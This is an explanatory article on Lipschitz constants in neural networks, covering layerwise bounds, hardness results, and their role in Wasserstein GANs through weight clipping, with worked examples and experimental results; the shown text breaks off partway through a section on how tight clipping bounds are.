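# Lipschitz constraints on neural networks and weight clipping, from Wasserstein GANs to test-time control of output sensitivity

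## Why does bounding a network's Lipschitz constant limit how fast its output can change?

A function's Lipschitz constant limits how much its output can change when its input changes. If the constant is 3, moving the input by some distance moves the output by at most three times that distance, wherever the move starts. A trained neural network is a function, for example from an image to a label or from sensor readings to a steering angle. Some networks are so sensitive that an alteration too faint for a person to notice can change the label they give a photograph, so researchers have looked for ways to keep the constant small. One of the crudest is weight clipping, which forces every weight (a number the network learns in training) into a fixed interval. It became widely known in 2017 through Wasserstein GANs, a family of image generators.

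### The constant and the steepest slope

Take a function f of one variable. It is K-Lipschitz if, for every pair of inputs x and y,

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ K · |x − y|

and its Lipschitz constant is the smallest K for which this holds. On a graph, the condition rules out any chord steeper than K. The function 3x + 7 has constant 3, since the 7 drops out in the subtraction. The sine has constant 1. The function x² has none on the whole line, because its slope grows without limit, but on the interval from −1 to 1 it has constant 2. A bounded interval is no guarantee either: Dölz, Multerer and Palma (2026), in *Beyond Lipschitz*, give the square root on the interval from 0 to 1, which is continuous and has no finite constant, since its slope goes to infinity near zero.

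Networks take and return lists of numbers, so we replace the absolute values with lengths. The usual measure of length is the Euclidean norm ‖v‖, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The constant depends on the norm, so from here on K means the Euclidean constant unless stated otherwise.

For a function with several inputs and one output, the gradient ∇f(x) lists the slope along each input, and its norm is the slope in the steepest direction. On a convex domain (a set that contains the straight segment between any two of its points) the Lipschitz constant equals the largest gradient norm. To see why it can be no larger, pick x and y and walk along the segment between them. By the mean value theorem there is a point z on the way with f(x) − f(y) = ∇f(z) · (x − y), and a dot product never exceeds the product of the two lengths, so |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ ‖∇f(z)‖ · ‖x − y‖. It can be no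 smaller either, because a very short step from x along the gradient changes the output by almost exactly ‖∇f(x)‖ per unit of distance. (Strictly the constant is the supremum, as the function may approach its steepest slope without reaching it.)

Without the condition on the domain, a function's Lipschitz constant can exceed its largest slope. For example, suppose a function equals 0 from 0 to 1, equals 1 from 1.1 to 2, and is undefined in between. Its slope is zero wherever it is defined, but its Lipschitz constant is 10, because the output jumps by 1 between inputs 0.1 apart. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) point out in their survey, *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, that this problem rarely arises for networks, because one can usually treat the whole input space as their domain. For a network with several outputs, the Jacobian, the matrix of all the partial derivatives, replaces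 the gradient, and the largest factor by which it stretches a vector replaces the gradient norm.

### Layer by layer

A plain feedforward network alternates linear layers and activation functions. A linear layer multiplies its input vector x by a weight matrix W and adds a bias vector b. An activation function then transforms the result nonlinearly, usually entry by entry. The most common one, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The output goes into the next linear layer. Without activation functions, the whole network would be equivalent to a single linear layer. Training adjusts the weights and biases, which then stay fixed, so the trained network is a fixed function of its input.

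The Lipschitz constant of a linear layer Wx + b is the largest factor by which W can scale a vector's length, because the bias cancels in (Wx + b) − (Wy + b) = W(x − y). This factor is the spectral norm ‖W‖, which equals the largest singular value of W. A diagonal matrix with entries 3 and 0.5 has spectral norm 3, although it shrinks some vectors. For large matrices, the power method finds the norm by starting with a random vector and repeatedly multiplying it by W, then by the transpose of W, and rescaling it to length one, until it settles in the direction that W stretches most. Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, adapted this method to the convolutional layers of image networks, where the full matrix is too large to write out.

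For an activation that acts on each entry separately, the Lipschitz constant is its steepest slope. ReLU has slope 0 or 1, so its constant is 1. The sigmoid s(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) has slope s(1 − s), which peaks at s = 1/2, so its constant is 1/4. Scaman and Virmaux had listed the sigmoid at 1, a valid bound but four times too large, and Luo and colleagues correct it in their survey. Their table also lists 1 for the hyperbolic tangent and about 1.13 for GELU, a smoothed relative of ReLU.

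Each output of softmax, the function that turns a vector of scores into probabilities, depends on every score, so finding its Lipschitz constant requires the whole Jacobian. Many papers took the constant to be 1, and at least one gave 1/4. Nair (2025), in *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz*, proved that it is exactly 1/2 in every p-norm with p ≥ 1, including the Euclidean norm. Softmax is most sensitive when two scores are nearly tied and all the others are far lower. With two scores at 0 and eight at −20, Nair measured a ratio of output change to input change of 0.49999995 for a tiny step in the direction that changes the output most.

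What links the layers is the composition rule. Let f run first, with constant K_f, and g second, with constant K_g. Then

‖g(f(x)) − g(f(y))‖ ≤ K_g · ‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ K_g · K_f · ‖x − y‖

so the constant of the combination is at most the product of the two. Apply the rule through a network of L linear layers whose activations have constant 1, and it follows that

K ≤ ‖W₁‖ · ‖W₂‖ · … · ‖W_L‖.

A network's Lipschitz constant K is at most the product of its layers' constants. The constant of a sum is at most the sum of the constants, so a residual block, which adds its input x to its own result φ(x), has a constant of at most 1 plus that of φ. The product bound also explains why limiting individual weights helps. Small entries keep each weight matrix's spectral norm small, and small spectral norms keep K small for the whole network, though the resulting bound can be far above the true constant.

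A network small enough to check by hand shows the bound both succeeding and failing. Give it two inputs, two hidden ReLU units, one output and no biases. Let the first matrix have rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), and let the second be the single row (1, 1). Then

f(x) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

The first matrix sends (a, b) to (a + b, a − b), whose squared length is 2a² + 2b², so it stretches every vector by exactly √2. The second adds two numbers, and the sum is at most √2 times the length of the pair, reaching that bound when the two numbers are equal. The product bound is √2 · 1 · √2 = 2.

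Each hidden unit is either on or off at a given input, which divides the plane into four regions, and f is linear in each. Where x₁ exceeds |x₂|, both units are on, f equals 2x₁, and the gradient (2, 0) has norm 2. Where only one unit is on, the gradient is (1, 1) or (1, −1), with norm √2. Where both are off, the gradient is zero. *What training reveals about neural network complexity* (2021) explains that the global Lipschitz constant of any ReLU network is the largest gradient norm over all its linear regions. Here that gives K = 2, so the product bound is exact.

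If we delete the first input, the function becomes ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) = |x|, whose true Lipschitz constant is 1. Both matrices still have spectral norm √2, so the product bound is still 2. The bound is too large because it allows for both hidden units being on at once, which never happens with a single input. Bungert, Raab and colleagues (2021) use the absolute value to make the same criticism of layerwise bounds in their paper on *CLIP*, a method for penalising the Lipschitz constant during training.

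### Exact constants, bounds and estimates

Checking four regions is quick, but a network with n hidden units can have up to 2ⁿ on–off patterns, and no known general method avoids searching through them. Scaman and Virmaux proved that computing the exact constant is NP-hard even for ReLU networks with two linear layers, so no algorithm can do it in time polynomial in the network's size unless P equals NP, which most computer scientists doubt. They showed that a method for finding the constant could also be used to maximise a convex quadratic function over a cube, a problem already known to be hard.

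Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, later extended the hardness result to every p-norm and showed that for networks with three linear layers, even approximating the constant within a constant factor is NP-hard. Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana (2026), in *Convex Networks Remain Hard to Certify*, showed that the problem is also hard for convex networks, even though convex functions are easy to minimise. They considered sums of the form ReLU(a₁·x) + … + ReLU(a_n·x), the same type as the worked example. For these, K is the length of the longest vector that can be made by adding up a subset of a₁ to a_n. In the example the candidates are (1, 1), (1, −1) and their sum (2, 0), and the longest has length 2. With many vectors there are too many subsets to try, and deciding whether K reaches a given threshold is NP-complete.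 The exception is a network with one hidden layer and very few inputs, where the number of regions grows only polynomially with the number of hidden units, so it is feasible to check them all.

In practice, people bound K from above, for example with the product bound, and from below by sampling. To get the lower bound, they measure the gradient norm at many points, or the ratio of output change to input change over many pairs of inputs, and keep the largest value, though the true K may be larger.

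The product bound can be within a factor of three of the largest gradient norm found by sampling, or many orders of magnitude above it. In *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, Khromov and Singh (2023) trained a small classifier on points in a square. The largest gradient norm was 135.8 at the training points and 144.2 in a search over a million points across the whole square, while the product bound was 389.1. For ResNet50, a 50-layer image classifier, the same comparison left a gap of about 40 orders of magnitude. Scaman and Virmaux found that the gap grew with depth in networks with two inputs, where a fine grid search closely approximates the true constant. A four-layer network had a constant of about 6.6 and a product bound of 33, while a ten-layer network had a constant of about 17 and a product bound of more than 19,000. Pairwise ratios gave an accurate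 estimate in a case where the exact constant is known. On a single linear layer, Dölz and colleagues estimated 1.11 where the exact constant was 1.12.

The sampled figure is probably the one to use for describing how a network behaves near its data, but it is not a guaranteed upper bound, because the network may be steeper at a point nobody sampled. Xu and Sivaranjani (2025), in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, stress this limitation for estimates from automatic differentiation, the standard software technique for computing gradients, and instead offer certified upper bounds that hold within a limited region.

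A global Lipschitz constant covers all pairs of inputs, while a local constant covers only pairs inside some region. Shrinking that region to a single point gives the norm of the Jacobian there. In the worked example, the local constant is 2 wherever x₁ exceeds |x₂| and 0 wherever both units are off. The global constant is the largest of the local ones, so a local bound is often much tighter. The certified local bounds of Xu and Sivaranjani approach the Jacobian norm as the region shrinks to a point. Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, generally have only local constants. Their standard attention layers compute scores by multiplying two linear functions of the input, which makes the scores grow like x², and Luo and colleagues note that such layers have no finite global constant. These layers do have a finite constant on any bounded set of inputs.

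### Drift away from the data, and error on it

Let x₀ be a training point and x an input at distance d from it. Put the two into the definition and the result is immediate:

‖f(x) − f(x₀)‖ ≤ K · d.

The output at x can differ from the output at x₀ by at most K times the distance between x and x₀. This bound holds for every input, including inputs unlike anything in the training set, provided K is the network's global Lipschitz constant or an upper bound on it. A local Lipschitz constant also works if its region contains both points. The largest gradient found at the training points does not guarantee the bound, because the gradient may be larger somewhere between x₀ and x.

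The Lipschitz bound describes a worst case, and some functions change much less than it allows. Dölz and colleagues give the example of the hyperbolic tangent on the interval from −100 to 100. Its Lipschitz constant is 1, so the bound allows a change of 200 from one end to the other, but the function actually changes by less than 2. ReLU networks have no such built-in limit on their output. They consist of finitely many linear pieces, so along any straight line away from the data, a ReLU network eventually enters its last piece, where its output changes at a constant rate. That rate is at most K, and unless it is zero, the change in output keeps growing in proportion to distance.

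The same inequality, turned round, sets a price. Suppose two training inputs x₁ and x₂ have targets y₁ and y₂. A network that hits both targets exactly has to satisfy |y₁ − y₂| ≤ K · ‖x₁ − x₂‖, and therefore

K ≥ |y₁ − y₂| / ‖x₁ − x₂‖.

Targets of 0 and 1 at inputs 0.1 apart need a K of at least 10. Now hold the network to K = 2. Its outputs at the two inputs can differ by at most 0.2, while the targets differ by 1, so the two errors together come to at least 0.8 and at least one of them is 0.4 or more. The best it can do is to output 0.4 and 0.6. In return, at an input 5 away from the data, the allowed drift falls from 50 to 10. Other values of K follow in the same way:

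| Largest K allowed | Least possible value of the larger error | Allowed drift at distance 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 50 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 25 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 10 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 5 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

Each unit taken off K removes 5 from the allowed drift and adds 0.05 to the unavoidable error. The drift also depends on how far away the new input lies, so a tighter bound reduces it more for more distant inputs. The error depends on the steepest step in the data. If the inputs were 4 apart, a K of 0.25 would be enough to fit them exactly, and a limit of 2 would add no error. If the step from 0 to 1 were only measurement noise around a true value of 0.5, outputs of 0.4 and 0.6 would be closer to the truth than a perfect fit.

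Penalizing K during training leads to the same trade-off. Bungert and colleagues add the Lipschitz constant, with an adjustable weight, to the training loss. They prove that as the weight rises, the optimal network's training error never falls and its Lipschitz constant never rises. As the weight grows without bound, the network approaches one that returns the same output for every input. For squared error, that output is in general the average of the training targets, which is 0.5 in the example above, matching the last row of the table. They also fitted networks to noisy samples of a simple curve. With a heavy penalty, the network was very smooth and missed the curve badly at the ends of the interval. As they lowered the penalty, it moved steadily closer to the curve.

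To fit a whole dataset perfectly, K must be at least the largest of these ratios over all pairs of points. With a single output, some function with that K does fit the data, though a particular network may be unable to represent it. A classical construction by McShane and Whitney gives the highest and lowest functions that fit for a given K, called the upper and lower envelopes. *A Closed-Form Formula for Consistent Lipschitz Regression on Metric Spaces* (2026) defines the upper envelope as the minimum, over all data points, of the target plus a term that grows with distance, and the lower envelope as the maximum of the target minus that term. In the Euclidean case, the term is K times the distance to the data point. Both envelopes pass through every data point, and every other K-Lipschitz function that does so lies between them. *Robust Pair--Restricted Lipschitz Regression with Global--Local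 Transfer* (2026) uses the gap between them at a new input to measure how strongly the data constrain the value there.

If the two training points are at 0 and 0.1 and K = 10, then at the input 5.1 the lower envelope is −49 and the upper envelope is 51. Every value in between is the output of some 10-Lipschitz function that fits the data perfectly, and neither the data nor the bound gives a reason to prefer one of these values over another.

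A Lipschitz bound K limits how fast a network's output can change, but it doesn't make extrapolated values correct. A small enough K can even guarantee that they are wrong. Suppose the true quantity rises with slope 3 beyond the last training point, and a network with K = 2 is correct at that point. At distance 5, the true value has risen by 15 and the network's output by at most 10, so the output is off by at least 5, and the error keeps growing with distance.

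## Why did Wasserstein GANs need a Lipschitz bound, and how did weight clipping supply it?

A Wasserstein GAN uses a Lipschitz bound to keep a measurement meaningful, rather than to limit drift. One of its two networks scores images, and the gap between the average scores of real and generated images measures how far apart the two collections are. Without a limit on that network's slope, training could increase the gap indefinitely, and the gap would no longer measure that distance. Weight clipping was a simple way to impose the limit.

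Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues introduced the generative adversarial network (GAN) in *Generative Adversarial Nets* (2014). A GAN consists of two neural networks that train against each other. The generator turns a vector of random numbers into a sample, such as an image. The discriminator takes an image and returns the probability that it came from the training data rather than from the generator. Training alternates between adjusting the discriminator to tell real images from generated ones more reliably and adjusting the generator so that the discriminator gives its images higher probabilities. The generator receives no real images and learns only through the discriminator. The gradient of the discriminator's output with respect to a generated image indicates how to change that image to raise its probability, and the chain rule turns this into a change to the generator's weights.

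### How the original loss goes flat

In the original version, the discriminator D maximises the following quantity and the generator minimises it:

E_real[log D(x)] + E_gen[log(1 − D(x))]

Here E_real is the average over real samples, E_gen is the average over generated samples, and log is the natural logarithm. Goodfellow and colleagues showed that, for a fixed generator, the best possible discriminator is D(x) = p_real(x) / (p_real(x) + p_gen(x)), where the p's are the probability densities of x under the two distributions. With that discriminator in place, the quantity equals 2·JS − 2 log 2. JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of how much two distributions P and Q differ:

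JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M), with M = (P + Q)/2.

The Kullback-Leibler divergence KL(P‖M) is the average, over samples from P, of the log of P's density divided by M's. JS is 0 when the two distributions are the same and reaches its maximum, log 2 ≈ 0.693, when they do not overlap.

When the real and generated distributions don't overlap, a perfect discriminator returns 1 on every real image and 0 on every generated one. It can also be constant near each generated image, so its gradient there is zero and gives the generator no direction for improvement. Arjovsky and Bottou (2017), in *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*, proved that the generator's gradient shrinks to zero as the discriminator approaches this perfect one. Training the discriminator less can keep the gradient from vanishing, but a poor discriminator gives the generator inaccurate gradients.

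Images probably fall into this case most of the time. A colour image of 64 by 64 pixels has 12,288 numbers, while a generator may start from only 100 random ones, so its outputs lie on a surface of at most 100 dimensions, which has no volume in the full space. Real images seem to concentrate on a thin surface too. Two such surfaces generally don't meet, or they overlap in only a negligible part of each, much as two curves drawn on paper meet only at isolated points. Arjovsky and Bottou tested this on DCGAN, a widely used convolutional GAN. They froze its generator after 1, 10 and 25 passes through the data and trained a new discriminator from scratch each time. The new discriminator sometimes separated real from generated images perfectly in fewer than 50 steps, even after 25 passes, when the generated images looked very good. Over 4,000 steps of discriminator training, the generator's gradient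 norm fell by as much as five orders of magnitude.

### Two parallel lines

*Wasserstein GAN* (Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou, 2017) illustrates the problem with an example small enough to solve by hand. The real data are points (0, z) in the plane, with z uniform between 0 and 1, so they form a vertical segment of length 1. The generator produces points (θ, z), which form a parallel segment at horizontal offset θ. Its only parameter is θ, and the correct value is 0.

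The Wasserstein-1 distance W between two distributions is the least average distance that probability mass must travel to turn one into the other. For this reason it also goes by the name of earth mover's distance. In symbols,

W(P, Q) = min over γ of E_γ ‖x − y‖,

where γ is a transport plan, a way of pairing points x drawn from P with points y drawn from Q. (Strictly this is an infimum.) In the example, every bit of mass has to cross the horizontal gap, so no plan can cost less than |θ|. Moving each point straight across costs exactly |θ|, and therefore W = |θ|.

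For the Jensen-Shannon divergence, the mixture M puts half of its mass on each segment. On the real segment, the density of the real data is twice that of M, so KL(real‖M) = log 2. Likewise, KL(generated‖M) = log 2. The divergence is then ½ log 2 + ½ log 2 = log 2 for every offset except zero. Arjovsky and colleagues omit the two factors of ½ from their definition, which would make the value 2 log 2, about 1.386, but the log 2 they report depends on those factors.

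| Offset θ | Wasserstein-1 distance | Jensen-Shannon divergence | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.693 | infinite |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.693 | infinite |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.693 | infinite |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Gradient descent can reduce the Wasserstein distance, |θ|, but not the Jensen-Shannon divergence. Suppose θ starts at 1 and the step size is 0.1. The slope of |θ| is 1, so ten steps bring the generator to the right answer, θ = 0. The slope of the Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0, so θ stays at 1.

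The same holds for neural network generators in general. If the generator's weights change slightly from θ to θ′, one possible transport plan pairs the two images generated from the same random vector. The distance W between the old and new distributions is therefore at most the average distance between paired images, which is small. Arjovsky and colleagues use this argument to prove that, for any feedforward generator with ordinary random inputs, W is continuous in the weights and differentiable almost everywhere. Their parallel lines example shows that this is not true of the Jensen-Shannon divergence.

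Ordinary GANs may still be able to learn the parallel lines. Goodfellow and colleagues had already noticed the flat gradient, and in practice they had the generator minimise −log D instead of log(1 − D). If D = s(a), where a is the discriminator's raw score and s is the sigmoid, then the slope of log(1 − D) with respect to a is −D, and the slope of −log D is −(1 − D). When the discriminator gives a generated image a probability of 0.001 of being real, the first slope has size 0.001 and the second 0.999.

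Fedus, Rosca and colleagues (2017), in *Many Paths to Equilibrium*, ran the parallel-lines experiment with this second loss, and the generated line moved onto the real one. They point out that the vanishing-gradient argument applies to the first loss, which almost nobody used to train GANs in practice. The fit got worse, though, when they embedded the line in a space with more dimensions and kept the learning rate fixed. Five discriminator updates per generator update caused no vanishing gradients, but a hundred updates gave worse results than one, five or ten.

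Arjovsky and Bottou had a separate objection to −log D. When the discriminator is optimal, a generator step on this loss follows the gradient of KL(gen‖real) − 2·JS, and the negative second term pushes the two distributions apart. In their DCGAN test, the gradients from this loss grew and became noisier as the discriminator improved, and updating with them made the images worse. So neither loss let the generator reliably follow the gradient of a discriminator trained as well as possible. The case for the Wasserstein distance rests mostly on having a loss that becomes more reliable as the second network improves, and less on the claim that other GANs fail outright.

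### Why the critic must be 1-Lipschitz

Computing W from its definition means searching through all transport plans, which is hopeless for distributions of images. A theorem known as Kantorovich-Rubinstein duality turns this into a search over functions. The Wasserstein-1 distance equals the largest gap in average score that any 1-Lipschitz function f can create between the two distributions:

W(P, Q) = max over 1-Lipschitz f of ( E_P[f(x)] − E_Q[f(x)] )

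Half of the theorem takes one line. Pick any 1-Lipschitz f and any transport plan γ. The plan pairs points x that follow P with points y that follow Q, so

E_P[f] − E_Q[f] = E_γ[f(x) − f(y)] ≤ E_γ ‖x − y‖.

The inequality is the Lipschitz condition with K = 1, applied to each pair. No 1-Lipschitz function can therefore have a score gap larger than the cost of any plan, including the one with the lowest cost. It is harder to prove that some 1-Lipschitz function has a score gap exactly equal to that lowest cost.

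On the parallel lines with θ > 0, that function is f(x₁, x₂) = −x₁. It equals 0 at every real point and −θ at every generated point, so the gap is θ. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, uses the same function for the simpler case of two single points.

The best function need not be a straight line. Weng (2019), in *From GAN to WGAN*, gives an example with ten shovelfuls of dirt in four piles of 3, 2, 1 and 4, which have to become piles of 1, 2, 4 and 3. The cheapest plan moves two shovelfuls from the first pile to the second, two from the second to the third, and one from the fourth to the third, for a total cost of 5. Now score the four positions 0, −1, −2 and −1, which never differ by more than 1 between neighbours. The first arrangement scores 0 − 2 − 2 − 4 = −8 and the second scores 0 − 2 − 8 − 3 = −13. The gap is 5 again. (Dividing by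 the ten shovelfuls gives a Wasserstein-1 distance of 0.5.)

Without the Lipschitz condition, the maximum doesn't exist. On the parallel lines, the function −100x₁ creates a gap of 100θ and −1000x₁ creates a gap of 1000θ, so a network trained to widen the gap would keep growing steeper. Limiting the function's height instead of its slope doesn't help. If f only has to stay between −1 and 1, it can score the whole real line 1 and the whole generated line −1, and the gap is 2 whether the lines are far apart or nearly touching. Arjovsky and colleagues note that this kind of limit leads to the total variation distance, up to a constant factor, and that this distance is as flat as the Jensen-Shannon divergence. The score gap reflects distance only if the score has to change gradually. *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026), an introductory text, describes the constraint's role in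 the same way.

A Wasserstein GAN replaces the discriminator with a critic, a network that returns an unrestricted number instead of a probability. Training the critic widens the gap between its average score on real images and its average score on generated ones, subject to a Lipschitz bound. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, for the best critic f, the gradient of W with respect to the generator's weights is minus the gradient of f's average score on generated images. In the parallel-lines example, when θ is positive, f gives each generated point a score of −θ, so the formula gives a slope of 1, which matches the slope of |θ|.

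### A bound of K instead of 1

Holding a network to exactly 1 is hard, so the method settles for some finite K. A function f is K-Lipschitz exactly when f/K is 1-Lipschitz. Multiplying every allowed critic by K multiplies every score gap by K, and therefore

max over K-Lipschitz f of ( E_P[f] − E_Q[f] ) = K · W(P, Q).

With the lines 0.5 apart, the largest gap is 0.5 for K = 1, 5 for K = 10, and 0.05 for K = 0.1. Dividing by K gives 0.5 in each case. For a family of neural networks, the largest gap equals K·W only if the family contains K times the best 1-Lipschitz critic, and is smaller otherwise. Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou call the assumption that the family contains this function pretty strong. If K is unknown, the gap gives the distance only up to an unknown factor.

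Reducing K cannot reduce the Wasserstein distance, which depends only on the two distributions. Luo and colleagues write the duality correctly in their survey, with 1/K in front of the maximum over K-Lipschitz functions, but wrongly conclude that reducing K can reduce the distance. Lowering K from 10 to 1 shrinks the critic's score gap by a factor of ten, but 1/K grows by the same factor, so the product is unchanged. Only training the generator to produce more realistic images reduces the distance.

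### The algorithm

Arjovsky and colleagues used the same settings in all their experiments. One round of training goes as follows:

1. Draw 64 real images and 64 random vectors, and run the vectors through the generator to get 64 generated images.
2. Run both batches through the critic, and subtract the average score of the generated images from the average score of the real ones.
3. Change the critic's weights to widen this gap, using the optimiser RMSProp with a learning rate of 0.00005.
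4. Clip the critic's weights with a threshold of c = 0.01, so that any weight above 0.01 becomes 0.01 and any weight below −0.01 becomes −0.01.
5. Repeat steps 1 to 4 until the critic has had five updates.
6. Draw 64 new random vectors, and change the generator's weights to raise the critic's average score on the images they produce, again using RMSProp with a learning rate of 0.00005.

The rounds continue until the generator converges. The critic gets five updates for each generator update because the gradient formula assumes the best possible critic, and more training brings the critic closer to that optimum. Goodfellow and colleagues had used one discriminator update per generator update, which required the least computation.

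Step 4 clips the weights themselves. Gradient clipping would only limit the size of the update in step 3, and many small updates could still add up to very large weights. The generator's weights stay unclipped because the duality puts no condition on it.

RMSProp divides each weight's gradient by a running average of that gradient's recent size, which probably makes the unknown K less of a problem. A constant factor of K in the critic's scores multiplies both the generator's gradient and the running average by K, so most of it cancels out of the step.

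### Why a box of weights implies a finite K

After step 4, every weight lies between −c and c. This caps each layer's spectral norm at a value that depends only on c and the layer's size, so the product bound gives a single K for every critic with weights in this range. Arjovsky and colleagues make the argument more abstractly. The allowed weights form a compact (closed and bounded) box, so every critic with weights in it is K-Lipschitz for some K that depends only on the box.

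A critic with one weight, f(x₁, x₂) = w·x₁, shows how this works on the parallel lines. The score gap between the real and generated points is −wθ, so for positive θ, training pushes w down without limit. Clipping stops w at −0.01. The gap is then 0.01·θ and the Lipschitz constant K is 0.01, so dividing the gap by K gives the correct distance, θ.

Adding a second layer with one weight v gives f = v·w·x₁. The best weights in the box are v = 0.01 and w = −0.01, and the gap falls to 0.0001·θ. K is a hundred times smaller, though the data and the clipping threshold are the same. In a critic with many wide layers, the sums run over many weights, and K can be large or small depending on the architecture. The threshold c therefore sets K only indirectly. Scaman and Virmaux proved that computing a network's exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard.

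### The bedroom experiments

The main experiments used LSUN-Bedrooms, a collection of bedroom photographs, at 64 by 64 pixels in colour. The baseline was a DCGAN trained in the standard way, with the −log D loss for the generator.

Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou first tested whether the critic's loss tracks image quality by training three pairs of generator and critic. In the first two pairs, the critic was a DCGAN discriminator without its final sigmoid, and the generator was either a DCGAN or a plain feedforward ReLU network with four hidden layers of 512 units. For these pairs, the estimated distance fell during training as the images visibly improved. In the third pair, both networks were plain feedforward ones and the learning rates were far too high. Training failed, and neither the estimate nor the images changed.

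*Wasserstein GAN* also plots a curve for standard GANs, using the discriminator's loss to estimate the Jensen-Shannon divergence. This estimate mostly stayed flat or rose, often very close to its maximum of log 2, even in a run where the images were improving. Plotting the generator's loss instead led to the same conclusion, that the curve did not reliably track image quality.

A loss that falls as the images improve lets people check whether a training run is working without looking at samples. The evidence that the loss tracks image quality is limited, because quality was judged by eye, with no numerical score to compare with the loss curves. Arjovsky and colleagues also say that the distance estimate can't be used to rank models with different critics, since the unknown scaling factor depends on the critic's architecture, as it does in the one-weight and two-weight examples. It is also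 unclear how close a critic of limited size comes to the true distance.

The second experiment varied the generator and kept the convolutional DCGAN design for the critic or discriminator. One of the three generators was a DCGAN without batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside a network to a standard size for each batch of data. This generator also had the same number of filters in every layer, which left it with less than a tenth of the usual number of parameters.

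| Generator | Wasserstein GAN | Standard GAN |
|---|---|---|
| DCGAN | high-quality images | high-quality images |
| DCGAN without batch normalisation, constant number of filters | still produced images | failed to learn |
| Plain network, four layers of 512 units | worse than with a DCGAN generator, better than the standard GAN | lower quality, with much mode collapse |

Mode collapse means that a generator produces only a few kinds of output, even when the training data is varied. Wasserstein and ordinary GANs did about equally well with the well-tuned architecture, but the Wasserstein GAN kept working with generators known to do badly in ordinary GANs.

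Arjovsky and colleagues saw no mode collapse in any of their Wasserstein GAN runs. The conference version, *Wasserstein Generative Adversarial Networks* (Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou, 2017), added a test on a mixture of eight Gaussian clusters arranged in a circle, where an ordinary GAN tends to jump from one cluster to another. The Wasserstein GAN first learned the rough circle and then the separate clusters. Arjovsky and colleagues argue that collapse is impossible if the critic trains to its optimum, because collapse happens when a generator optimises against a fixed discriminator. However, five critic updates per round don't guarantee an optimal critic, and *From Approximation to Emergence* warns that the Wasserstein objective neither rules out mode collapse nor ensures that a neural critic finds the best function. I'd treat the absence of collapse as a good result on two datasets, not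 a general property.

"Wasserstein GAN" compares a discriminator and a critic with clipped weights, both trained to the optimum on two Gaussian distributions. The discriminator became flat over most of the space, while the critic converged to a roughly straight line with a usable slope everywhere. The paper attributes the critic's shape to the limits on its weights, which allow the function to grow at most linearly.

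Wasserstein GAN training sometimes became unstable when the critic used a high learning rate or an optimiser with momentum, such as Adam with β₁ above zero. With momentum, each step follows a running average of past and current gradients. The critic's target changes as the generator changes, so old gradients can point in the wrong direction. In the unstable runs, the loss blew up and the images got worse. The cosine of the angle between Adam's step and the current gradient usually turned negative in these runs, and it did so in no others, so Adam was often moving the critic against its own gradient. Arjovsky and colleagues suspected that momentum was the cause and switched to RMSProp, which was known to cope with changing objectives.

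### "A clearly terrible way"

The paper that introduced weight clipping also contains its best-known criticism. Arjovsky and colleagues called clipping "a clearly terrible way to enforce a Lipschitz constraint" and gave two reasons, one for large thresholds and one for small ones.

If c is large, the weights can take a long time to reach their limits, which makes it harder to train the critic to its optimum. When a weight's gradient is steady, RMSProp moves the weight by about the learning rate at each step. At the default learning rate of 0.00005, a weight that starts at 0 therefore needs about 200 updates to reach the limit with the default c = 0.01, and would need about 20,000 with c = 1.

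If the clipping threshold c is small, gradients can vanish when the critic has many layers or lacks batch normalisation, as recurrent networks do. Each layer of the critic multiplies the gradient by its weights as the gradient passes back to the generator. In a chain of ten layers with one unit each, a threshold of 0.01 would shrink the gradient by a factor of at least 10²⁰. Wide layers shrink it much less, because they add up the contributions of many units, but the method does not balance the two effects. Vanishing gradients bring back the problem the Wasserstein distance was supposed to solve, since the generator gets very little information from a critic whose gradient is almost zero.

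Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou tried some simple variants, such as projecting the weights onto a sphere, and found little difference. They kept weight clipping because it was simple and already worked well, and they encouraged other researchers to find a better method.

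## How tight is the bound that weight clipping gives?

Weight clipping guarantees a finite Lipschitz constant, but the bound it gives can be more than a thousand times the network's actual constant. Some of the excess comes from bounding each layer using only the size of its largest weight, and some from multiplying the layer bounds together.

### From entries to layers

Take a weight matrix W with m rows and n columns, and let every entry lie between −c and c. Each output of the layer is the dot product of one row with the input x. A row has length at most c√n, so each output is at most c√n · ‖x‖ in absolute value. With m outputs, the whole output vector can be √m times as long:

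‖Wx‖ ≤ c · √(mn) · ‖x‖

The spectral norm is therefore at most c√(mn). A matrix whose entries all equal c reaches this value on an input whose entries are all equal, so no smaller figure holds for every clipped matrix. For L layers with activations of constant 1, the product bound becomes

K ≤ c^L · √(m₁n₁ · m₂n₂ · … · m_L n_L).

Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018), in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, derive this formula for ReLU networks with one output and note that the bound grows exponentially with depth and polynomially with width. *Weight Clipping for Deep Continual and Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves a version for the 1-norm, which measures a vector by the sum of its absolute values. In this norm, the Lipschitz constant of a matrix is the largest sum of absolute values in any column, which is at most c times the number of rows.

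### The same threshold, 134 or 0.09

In a network with three 512 by 512 weight matrices and ReLU between them, clipping at c = 0.01, the default in the Wasserstein GAN, limits each matrix's spectral norm to 0.01 · 512 = 5.12. The product bound on the network's Lipschitz constant is therefore 5.12³, or about 134.

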